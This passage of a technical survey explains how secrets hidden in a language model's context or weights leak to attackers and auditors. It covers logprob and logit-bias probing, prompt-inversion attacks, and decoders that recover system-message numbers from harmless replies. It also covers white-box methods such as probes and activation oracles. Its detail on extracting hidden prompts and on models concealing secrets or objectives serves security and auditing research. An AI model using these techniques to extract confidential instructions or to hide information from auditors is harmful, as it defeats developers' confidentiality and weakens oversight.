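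The difference may partly come from the test questions. On TOFU, the team tested RULE on the same 400 questions it had used to sample leaks for training. On MUSE-News, it generated separate training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test questions. The near-zero figure shows that RULE can stop a model answering questions it was trained on, but is weaker evidence that RULE works on new questions.

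The TOFU figure is also far below the control's 62%. If a model like this still guesses at an author's genre but never guesses the right one, someone who knows which genres an untaught model would suggest could look for the missing one.

### Reading the probabilities directly

An interface that reports token probabilities makes it unnecessary to keep sampling until a rare token appears. In the two-token example, one request would show that "Yes" has a probability of 0.0009. Estimating that number to within about 10% by sampling would take roughly 110,000 replies.

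Interfaces usually report log-probabilities, or logprobs, and only for the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per position. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found that commercial interfaces commonly stop at 20. Newer reasoning models may return none. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports an error message that GPT-5.2 does not support logprobs, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

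A tester can sometimes use the logit bias setting to measure a token outside the top 20. According to OpenRouter, this setting adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Under greedy decoding, the tester raises the bias on "Yes" until the model picks it. In the example, this happens just above 7, which is the gap between the top token's logit and that of "Yes". Halving the search range with each request finds the gap to within 0.01 in about 14 requests. A provider can block this method by removing the setting.

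Reported token probabilities can vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, and the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Other users' requests on the same machine can affect the calculation, and successive requests may go to different machines. Testers can account for this variation by averaging over many requests and using a statistical test.

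The test uses one token of output and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. An auditor could use it to detect that a provider has changed a model. To link a difference to the secret, the museum would still need to compare several copy models with several original ones.

Token probabilities can also reveal an answer when training has made it much less likely than it would be in a model that never learned it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, each in one of 12 cities, and then made them unlearn 48 of the birthplaces. The control never learned those 48. In GPT-2 Small, the control gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, or about one chance in 8,000. Two models unlearned with NPO gave it −33 and −36 nats. Even −33 nats is about one chance in 200 trillion, so repeated sampling would be very unlikely to find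 the answer.

Every unlearned model Kaleem tested showed a gap of this kind. Some of the gap was general damage, because NPO also lowered the log-probability of cities by 10 to 17 nats for people no model had learned about. For the forgotten people, it fell by a further 8 to 10 nats in GPT-2 Small and 13 to 32 in the other model, Qwen3-0.6B. An interface limited to the top 20 tokens might not show such a low probability, but it could show that an expected city is missing.

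An earlier result by Yang and Yeung goes the other way, although Kaleem treats it as the same effect. Yang and Yeung tested unlearned models that seemed adequate on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than if the models had never learned them. A lower loss means a higher probability, so the models still contained the facts. The museum should therefore test wordings that its training didn't use, and treat a probability well above or well below the control's as a possible leak.

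### Recovering a hidden prompt

If the secret is in the context, an attacker can try to reconstruct the text from the model's next-token probabilities. Morris, Zhao and colleagues introduced this technique in *Language Model Inversion* (2023), where they trained a second model to write out the prompt from those probabilities.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for recovering hidden prompts from next-token probabilities that is more accurate than earlier methods and needs fewer probabilities. A model computes its whole next-token distribution from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so a few thousand probabilities are enough to work out the rest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper estimates that an attacker needs about 4,600 probabilities per position instead of 100,277.

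The saving let the researchers use many positions in the reply. Using more positions helps because replies tend to echo the prompt, and some parts of the prompt have no visible effect until later in the reply. With 64 positions, the researchers recovered 51% of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. For coding prompts, the figures were 60% and 17%.

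System messages, where the museum might put its catalogue, were much harder to recover. The method scored 34 and 38 on two collections of them, where 100 means the recovered text has exactly the right tokens. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 44 and 51. Nazir and colleagues think later training makes models less likely to repeat these messages.

More recent methods work from ordinary text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who sees one reply to a hidden user prompt, or several replies under a hidden system message. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) use a single reply. They generate many texts with the target model, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a new model on the result. The new model learns to predict the previous token, so it can start from a reply and write a likely prompt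 backwards. They report better results than earlier methods on token-matching measures.

This kind of inversion looks for a prompt that would produce a similar reply, but that prompt may not be the real one. If the museum's model refuses in exactly the same way whether the catalogue says "copy" or "original", no method can recover that word from the refusal. Inversion also recovers only the context, so to find a secret in the weights, the tester has to ask about the painting and compare the probabilities of "copy" and "original" in the two models.

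### When sampling helps

Sampling at high temperature did little to help an auditor extract secrets from the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep them. But the auditor saw one high-temperature reply at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure how leaks build up over repeated samples. On Taboo, the auditor guessed the secret word about 2% of the time. If each new reply gave the same chance, 100 guesses would have an 87% chance of including the word, but nearly all the other guesses would be wrong.

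Repeated sampling can reveal a secret only if the secret is still probable enough to appear within the number of replies the tester can collect. A model that has learned an answer may still not produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes models that ranked a correct answer above every incorrect candidate but didn't produce it in 1,000 attempts. A series of replies without the secret therefore only puts an upper bound on the probability that it will appear in a reply.

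The tester also has to recognise the secret. This is easy for a storeroom password, because an attacker can try every candidate on the door. It is harder for the painting, because either model will eventually say both "copy" and "original". Suppose the copy model says "copy" in 0.3% of replies and the original model in 0.1%. A visitor who collects 1,000 replies and guesses "copy" after seeing the word at least twice will be right 77% of the time. Guessing "copy" after seeing it only once will often be wrong, because the original model has a 63% chance of saying it at least once.

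## Testing replies that never mention the secret

A visitor may be able to learn about the painting without asking about it. The museum's model also writes stories for children and helps people plan lunch, but the staff included no such requests in the concealment training. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models give away a secret in replies to unrelated requests. In all three, the model's context contained the secret and an instruction to keep it.

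### Why unrelated replies can depend on a secret

A model computes each next-token distribution from its whole context, including parts unrelated to the request. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different contexts almost never produce exactly the same activations at the last token. For any two contexts, the difference between these activations is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of hitting. The proof rules out the first case by giving one setting of the weights for which the activations differ, and shows that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into the set where they match. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends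 the result from activations to next-token distributions.

So if the museum put its catalogue in the system message and swapped "copy" for "original", the next-token distribution would change at least slightly, whatever the visitor asked, and the model could not satisfy noninterference exactly. But the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, and it sets no minimum size for the change. If the swap altered the probability of a long reply about the café by one in a million, a visitor would need trillions of replies to detect it. Only experiments can show whether the differences are large enough to matter.

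Leaks can be large even when the secret seems irrelevant to the replies. Hu and colleagues used a system message to tell a model to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, then had it continue lists of numbers 10,000 times. They searched for the system message that made those lists most probable, and 18 of the 20 messages they recovered named the right animal. However, they had not told the model to hide its preference.

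In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with ordinary text in 13 models and named it semantic leakage. A model told that a man likes yellow may say that he works as a school bus driver. The model might be guessing what kind of person likes yellow, so Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tried details about somebody else. They told nine models that Henry likes koalas and asked for Michael's favourite food. All nine gave answers closer in meaning to koalas than they would have otherwise. In a related test of four models, the text described someone walking past a shop or other place that people associate with one gender. This multiplied the odds that the models would continue with that gender's pronoun by about 1.9, compared with 2.2 when the person went in and used the place.

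A secrecy instruction may add to the problem, because it has to mention what the model should avoid. Mann, Saxena and Tandon report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) that telling a model not to mention something can make the model more likely to produce it immediately afterwards. Ramnauth and Scassellati found in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) that forbidden concepts continued to influence what models wrote even when the models avoided the forbidden words.

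### Stories that lean towards or away from a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "entropy", and asked each for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and chose which one had been written with a given secret. Random guessing would be right half the time. Some models tended to pick whichever story came first, so Holtzman and West showed every pair in both orders.

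No story contained its secret word, but many described things closely related to it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The table shows how often the reader chose correctly under two instructions. The milder instruction was not to mention the word or hint at it, and the stronger one was to avoid any theme, image or word associated with it.

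| Writer and reader | Milder instruction | Stronger instruction | Stronger instruction, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

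Under the stronger instruction, most models wrote stories so unlike the secret that the reader usually picked the wrong one. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour. A reader who is wrong 91% of the time can reach 91% accuracy by choosing the other story instead. An attacker can learn whether to reverse the answers by practising on the same model with their own secrets. For GPT-5.4, the stronger instruction therefore raised the leak on Smith's measure from about 0.22 bits to 0.87, out of a possible 1.

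The stronger instruction did help against an attacker with no candidates in mind. When the reader had 20 guesses to name the secret word, it succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the milder instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. This would be little help to the museum, because everyone knows the painting is either a copy or the original, which gives an attacker just two candidates.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Each comes from 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories, one for each secret word, so one unusual story affects 13% of the comparisons. GPT-5.4's 41.9% is weak evidence of avoidance by itself, but the model also scored below 50% on two other lists of words. The 8.8% is much harder to explain as chance.

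Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, better than DeepSeek itself, so finding the clues doesn't depend on a model recognising its own habits. A better reader might therefore also find a leak in the stories DeepSeek wrote under the stronger instruction, which DeepSeek matched no better than chance. The two smallest Llama models leaked nothing detectable, while accuracy reached 84% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

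Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second word instead of the secret. For Llama 4, the reader's success rate fell to 51% on the real secret but was 71% on the decoy. They always paired the same decoy with the same secret, so an attacker who knew the pairs could have inferred the secret from the decoy. A developer using this method would have to choose the decoy at random.

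### Recovering numbers from harmless replies

Fairoze and colleagues used numbers as secrets, which makes it easier to measure how much an attacker recovers. For each of eight commercial models, they put 1,000 random numbers in the system message, one at a time, and sent 18 kinds of harmless request. Some asked for lists of numbers, others for a recipe or the score sheet of an imaginary match. They trained small models, called decoders, to predict the secret from the replies. As a control, they trained the same decoders on replies paired with shuffled secrets, and their advantage over guessing nearly disappeared.

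With four-digit secrets, the best attack recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. For secrets of four digits or more, the attacks never did better than chance on Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano, although both leaked one-digit secrets. These figures are the best results from many combinations of request and decoder, so they probably slightly overstate the attack's success.

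One attack recovers the secret digit by digit. The attacker asks for 100 random four-digit numbers and uses a trained decoder to predict the secret's first digit from them. If the prediction is 7, the attacker next asks for 100 numbers that start with 7, and so on. This raised the success rate on Opus from 44% to 82% but lowered it on Gemini. Collecting the training data for Opus would cost about $5,000, but the attacker pays this only once and can then use the decoder against anyone whose secret is in that model's context.

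These decoders recovered the most from lists of numbers with the same number of digits as the secret, and almost nothing from open-ended writing. Fairoze and colleagues therefore looked for other ways the secret might leak, using a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots. They deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. A classifier working from the meaning of the remaining text identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, they could identify the digit 41% of the time from response length alone.

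The museum model's longer café replies were an invented example, but this result shows that the length of a commercial model's replies can depend on a secret. The classifiers' task was easy in one respect, because there were only ten possible secrets and the classifiers had been trained on all ten. An attacker interested in the painting would have to train a classifier on only two possible secrets.

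The team also gave Opus a random selection of personal facts about one imaginary user, had it write things like work emails, and trained a classifier to tell whether a particular fact had been in the context. With false alarms held to 2.4%, the classifier detected 14% of the facts that were present, while a model looking for explicit mentions detected 8%. In one case, the context said the user had read two books on adoption, and the classifier detected this from an email about productivity that didn't mention the books.

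### How a missing number reveals a secret

Fairoze and colleagues think much of this leakage comes from the model avoiding the secret. If a model never writes its own PIN, an observer can work out the PIN by finding which number is missing from its replies.

Suppose a model has a two-digit PIN and, when asked for random numbers, picks evenly from the other 99 possibilities. An attacker crosses off every number that appears. After 200 numbers, about 14 candidates remain on average, including the PIN. After 500, fewer than two remain, and after 1,000 the PIN is almost always the only one left. If the model had chosen evenly from all 100 numbers, the attacker would have learned nothing by crossing numbers off.

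Real models produce some numbers more often than others, which can make a missing number more obvious. If a model normally includes 73 in 60% of its lists but never includes it when 73 is its PIN, an attacker who starts with 100 equally likely candidates should be about 50% confident that 73 is the PIN after five lists without it, and 99% confident after ten.

Words can work in the same way. Suppose visitors ask how to get a second printout of their ticket, and the museum's original model uses the word "copy" in 90% of its answers. Concealment training has reduced the copy model's rate to 60%. A visitor who knew both rates could correctly identify the model from one such answer 65% of the time.

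Something like this happened in the story experiment. Under the stronger instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even when the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. If it always behaved this way, one story set elsewhere would raise the probability that the secret was "lighthouse" from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 5, and four such stories would raise it to about 91%. But only one story had "lighthouse" as its secret, so nobody knows how consistent the pattern is.

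To measure avoidance, Fairoze and colleagues compare how often a model writes its secret with how often the number would appear by chance:

$$\text{avoidance} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

For two-digit secrets, the chance rate is 1%. A model scores 1 if it never writes its secret and 0 if it writes it at the chance rate. Because the secrets are random, a model whose output didn't depend on them would score about 0 on average, even if it wrote some numbers more often than others.

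Across the eight models, avoidance and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three clearly leaky ones, the correlation was 0.5, which means very little because three models can produce only four different values. Opus avoided its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

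In a better test of the explanation, the context included other numbers of the same length, and the model was told to protect only one. Decoders recovered two-digit protected numbers from Gemini 3.1 Pro 54% to 62% of the time, but recovered the unprotected numbers no more often than chance. Gemini never wrote the protected number, while Opus wrote it 2 to 11 times less often than the unprotected numbers. Having a number in the context was therefore not enough to cause the leak. For Opus, placing the secret in a personal file among many other numbers reduced recovery from 38% to 3%.

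The decoder always identified the first digit of Gemini's eight-digit secrets, which can't be explained by Gemini avoiding only the exact secret. That kind of avoidance can expose a four-digit secret. If an attacker already knows that the secret starts with 739, they can ask for numbers beginning with those digits, and the missing one soon stands out because there are only ten. But an eight-digit secret is one of 100 million numbers, so its absence from a list is no clue. Gemini must also have changed how it chose other numbers, perhaps by avoiding numbers that began like the secret.

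### Scoring every candidate with the model's own weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't need to know whether a model was avoiding its PIN or favouring it. With the model's weights, their attacker scores each candidate PIN s by how probable it makes an observed list:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid c(s),\, y_{<t})$$

Here c(s) is the context with the candidate filled in, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the list. If the candidates are equally likely and the attacker's copy matches the real model and its settings, choosing the candidate with the highest score is the best possible strategy for a single list. The 77% success rate at telling five conditions apart is therefore close to the full size of that leak, whereas a trained decoder may miss some of the information leaked in a reply.

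Success on single lists stayed above 73% after the team removed lists containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. In the test that used about 20 filtered lists per PIN, the attack recovered 24 of 50 PINs. The right PIN was among its top five guesses in 36 cases and its top ten in 42. The attack fully scored only about 300 promising candidates per PIN, because scoring all 10,000 would have taken 200,000 runs of the model. This shortlist left out the right PIN in four cases, so a more thorough search might do better.

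The effect was weaker in other small models. The team recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B, although single lists from both models still revealed the condition more often than chance.

The team trained simple classifiers called linear probes to test whether the PIN was present in Qwen3-8B's activations as the model began a list. A probe trained on 90 PINs identified the first digit of 30 new ones with 98% accuracy, and the average over all four digits was about 80%. A probe trained with shuffled labels scored 13.5%. These results show that the digits were present in the activations, but not that they caused the changes in the model's lists. The team tried to test for a causal effect by altering the activations. Some alterations changed detection by as much as 80 percentage points, but the average effect was about zero.

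The researchers also tried to hide the leak by adding random noise to the logits of the 22 tokens that the model uses to write numbers. The attack recovered one of six PINs with moderate noise and none with strong noise. It recovered four of six without noise, but that run used weights stored at higher precision. A fairer baseline may be the main experiment, where the attack recovered 48% of PINs at the same lower precision as the noise runs. At that rate, it would recover at most one of six by chance about 13% of the time, and none about 2% of the time. The strong noise probably helped, but it is unclear whether the moderate noise did.

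The noise made the model only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Software that randomly changes the probabilities of the model's number tokens seems likely to make it bad at arithmetic, but that would hardly affect its score on the Wikipedia test.

### Tasks with little variety

A secret can change a reply only where the model could plausibly have written something else. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore learned nothing about the PIN from the lists of numbers from 1 to 10, which were nearly identical.

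Holtzman and West found the same with short jokes. Readers matched jokes to secret words between 46% and 55% of the time, about as well as guessing. Opus told the same joke, about why scientists don't trust atoms, for 11 of the 15 secrets.

The jokes may still have leaked something that these readers could not detect. For the other four secrets, Opus told a joke about a library, which it also told all 15 times when it had no secret. Anyone who knew this could infer from the atom joke that Opus probably had a secret word. The difference might come from the instruction, since the system message was different when Opus had no secret. Some words might also reliably produce the atom joke and others the library joke, but one joke per word is too few to tell.

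Limiting variety protects long secrets better than short ones. A model that always tells one of two jokes can reveal at most one bit per joke. One bit is far too little to reveal a four-digit PIN, but enough to reveal whether the painting is a copy.

### Why stronger secrecy instructions have opposite effects

The three studies seem to disagree about whether a stricter instruction helps.

| | Fairoze and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Holtzman and West |
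|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mostly lists of numbers | Lists of ten even numbers | Short stories |
| Model in this row's example | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Attacker | Decoder trained under one instruction | The model's own weights | A reader with no training |
| Success with a mild instruction | 5% of digits | 79% | 78% |
| Success with the strictest instruction | 64% of digits | 44% | 25% |
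| Success by guessing | 10% of digits | 20% | 50% |

One explanation fits much of this. A model may lean towards its secret, away from it or neither way, and a stricter instruction pushes it further away. If the model starts out leaning towards the secret, stricter instructions first reduce the leak, then increase it again once the model leans away. GPT-5.4's stories followed this pattern. The reader was right 99% of the time with no instruction to keep the word secret, 42% under the milder instruction and 9% under the stronger one.

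If this explanation is right, a casual instruction left Opus's number lists close to neutral, and a long confidentiality policy pushed them away from the secret. Qwen3-8B's lists may have leaned toward the secret to begin with. About 2% of them contained the PIN, whereas a list of ten random even numbers below 10,000 has only a 0.2% chance of containing any particular even number. Three of the four PINs were odd, so they shouldn't have appeared in lists of even numbers at all. But the share of lists containing the PIN stayed between 2% and 4% however strict the instruction was, which this explanation doesn't predict.

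The instructions also differed. Fairoze and colleagues' strictest version was a page of rules against stating, encoding or confirming a "protected value". Bhardwaj and colleagues told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, to act as if there were no password, or to expect an audit for leaks. These instructions target the password's influence itself, which might work better than forbidding the model to write the number.

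Some of the disagreement comes from the attackers. Fairoze and colleagues trained their decoder under one instruction and used it unchanged under the other four, so its poor results with casual instructions could mean that the leak took a form it wasn't trained to detect. They also tested it on only ten secrets, so a decoder that ignored the replies could easily score 5% or 15%. However, they found separately that Opus hardly avoided its secret under casual instructions, which makes it more likely that the leak was small. In the story experiment, the untrained reader's score falls below 50% when the model avoids the secret, which can be mistaken for better protection.

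Two measures of the same text can move in opposite directions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question with its answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. When they told it not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. But seeing the answer narrowed the model's choice of each next token more than it had without this instruction, so by that measure the answer influenced the text more.

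The museum therefore can't assume that a stricter instruction is safer. It would have to test each wording separately, using an attacker trained on that wording that can infer the secret from what the replies avoid as well as from any hints they contain.

### Secrets in the weights

None of the three studies trained a model to conceal its secret. They put the secret in the context, where it may affect unrelated replies more strongly than it would if it were stored in the weights. The attackers also had a lot of information in advance. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder needs the number of digits in the secret, Bhardwaj and colleagues' attacker has nearly the whole system message, and Holtzman and West's reader is told which word to look for. Fairoze and colleagues expect little leakage from a general instruction to be discreet that doesn't single out a value. They also showed that an attacker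 can insert instructions that make an AI agent encode a secret in its replies, but that channel is deliberate and provides little evidence about accidental leaks.

The closest evidence on how training affects these leaks comes from OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. Fairoze and colleagues gave each version two-digit secrets, which start with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After their decoder read the replies, 2.91 bits of uncertainty remained for the base model and 1.37 for the final model. Training to imitate example conversations accounted for about 1 bit of the drop, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers for about 0.5. Training on pairs of better and worse replies made almost no difference.

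This was general training to follow instructions and solve problems, and the secret was still in the context. The result suggests that a model can leak more as it gets better at following a secrecy instruction, but it doesn't show what happens when the training itself teaches a model to conceal a particular fact. Ashok and colleagues' classifier could tell from unrelated stories that a model had been trained to conceal something, but it didn't identify the secret.

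The museum can test its own models directly by sending unrelated requests to both the copy model and the original. If it doesn't know what kind of difference to look for, it can adapt a test that *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes for comparing two system messages:

1. Send each request many times to both models.
2. Convert every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
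3. Average the embeddings for each model and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Mix the replies together, split them at random into two groups and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

If the two models' averages are less similar than those of nearly all the random groups, the models write differently. As before, the museum has to compare several models of each kind. The test can miss a leak that doesn't change the average meaning. For example, one model might alternate between very cheerful and very gloomy stories while the other writes neutral ones.

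For that reason, the staff should also train a classifier on the individual replies. The requests should include stories, which leave the model many choices, and practical questions that would normally be answered using the word "copy", such as how to get a second ticket. If the copy models use the word less often than the originals when answering those questions, its absence reveals the secret.

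## Testing activations and weights

A classifier trained on replies uses only the words the model sampled. Someone with the weights can also look for the secret in the activations that produced those words. They can compare the weights with another model's, or train the model further and see what it then reveals.

### What the activations have to contain

A model computes each next-token distribution from the activations in its last layer. If the copy model and the original model share that final step but give different distributions for the same text, their activations must differ too. With s for the secret and h for all the activations in a conversation, the mutual information satisfies

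$$I(s;\ \text{text}) \le I(s;\ h)$$

Any leak in the replies is therefore also present in the activations, and a white-box test could find leaks too faint to show up in a few hundred replies.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, and it gives no information about conversations in which the secret makes no difference. Cywiński and colleagues found with their white-box tools that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its activations may contain nothing about the answer at that moment. The museum should read the activations while the model does something that depends on the painting's status, such as suggesting an insurance value for it.

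If the secret is in the system message, the activations at the word "copy" in the catalogue encode that word whether or not the model ever uses it. Finding it there shows only that the catalogue is in the context. Reading the activations at the start of the reply is more informative.

### Turning activations into words

The logit lens is the simplest tool. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into logits, by rescaling them and multiplying them by a matrix W. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of an earlier layer ℓ:

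$$\text{logits}_\ell = W \cdot \text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This gives a ranked list of tokens. If "copy" ranks near the top at a layer halfway through the model, and the model then writes "I can't discuss that", the tester has a reason to investigate further.

The list contains only single tokens, so it can't show a secret that takes a sentence to state. The method also assumes that the middle layers encode words the same way the last layer does. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a variant, the tuned lens, that fits a separate correction for each layer. Neither version shows where a word came from. Any model that has just read a question about authenticity might have "copy" on its list, so the tester needs the original model's list for comparison.

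A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the tool returns descriptions such as "art forgery".

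The approximation loses information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied a published dictionary of 16,384 features to Gemma 2 9B and measured a normalised squared error of 0.21, so roughly a fifth of the signal was missing. The missing part could include a faint trace of the painting's status. A dictionary built from general text is also unlikely to contain a feature for one painting in one museum. The labels can be wrong too. Tiwari and colleagues cite a finding that features selected as signs of reasoning often just respond to particular words.

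### Linear probes and their controls

A tester uses a linear probe to answer one question, chosen in advance, from a model's activations. The tester collects activations h for which they already know the answer, then finds a list of weights w and a threshold b such that w·h is above b in the "copy" cases and below it in the others.

Activations are long lists of numbers, so a probe can easily find a pattern in noise. With 4,000 numbers per list and 400 examples, some probe will almost certainly fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. The tester therefore has to score the probe on new examples. The tester also has to repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did for their PINs, to measure the probe's accuracy when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

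When the secret is in the weights, the museum should train several copy models and several original models, test the probe on models it wasn't trained on, and shuffle the labels of whole models. Shuffling individual labels isn't enough. If the museum has one model of each kind, a probe could tell them apart by any accidental difference between the two training runs. The shuffled control would still score about 50%, so the result would look sound. With three models of each kind, there are ten ways to divide them into two equal groups, so the true division would come out best by luck one time in ten. With five of each, there are 126 ways, and the chance falls to one in 126.

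### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. The tester doesn't need labelled examples or a dictionary. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025), the procedure is:

1. Run the model under test on some text and save the activations from a layer about halfway through.
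2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains one placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question.
3. As the oracle processes the prompt, add each saved activation at its placeholder, rescaled to match the size of the oracle's own activations there.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The oracle is a copy of the original model with an adapter trained on about a million examples. These are questions about a system message, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the saved activations. None of the training activations come from a fine-tuned model, but Karvonen and colleagues still got better results with the oracle on the secret-keeping models than with any earlier white-box tool. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4%, and scored 59% on the side constraints, compared with 52%.

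An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything hidden, by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as a major frustration in evaluating oracles. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from text containing only a person's name. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the trained oracle answered 35% correctly.

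The fine-tuned models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked open-ended questions about these people. The oracle therefore missed most of what these models could answer when asked directly, so its failure to find a secret is weak evidence that the secret is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words.

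Oracles also guess without expressing doubt, because nobody trained them to express it, and Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong answers. One remedy, described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. This would not remove a consistent bias. For example, an oracle asked whether a painting is a copy might say yes every time because the question suggests it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the answers from such tools often come from their own knowledge instead of the tested model's. The museum can check for both problems by asking the same question about the original model's activations.

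### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A tool may correctly read something that has no effect on what the model writes. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by telling Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about factual statements. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they lined up with a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

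The team then removed features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

In a stricter test, where the team chose the features using half of the statements and measured their effect on the other half, the gap was smaller (12% versus 8.5%). Some gap was to be expected, because the team had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. Still, a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much the model relies on what the probe reads. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the count although probes could barely read it from them.

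If the museum publishes its weights and somebody can decode "copy" from the activations, the secret has leaked, whether or not the model uses that information. An auditor looking for a hidden objective needs more evidence, because a model may represent flattery simply because its input is about flattery. To show that the model acts on an objective, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

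### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

All these tools depend on the tester choosing a useful text to run through the model. Comparing two models depends less on that choice, because training can leave traces that appear when the model processes almost any text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They turned the average into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, a related tool that inserts activations into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. They also added a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With this addition, a model trained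 on false facts about baking began to write about cake methods when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The team gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

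The agent recovered specific details much less often, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models. An outsider who compared the museum's model with the public model it came from would probably learn that the training was about paintings and catalogues, but not that one painting is a copy. The museum can make a more precise comparison between its copy and original models, because both contain traces of catalogue training that should largely cancel out.

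Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recover implanted facts from the next-token distributions alone. They leave out the chat format, start the text with a vague opening, and exaggerate the difference between the two models at every token. A simple way to exaggerate it is

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{tuned}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

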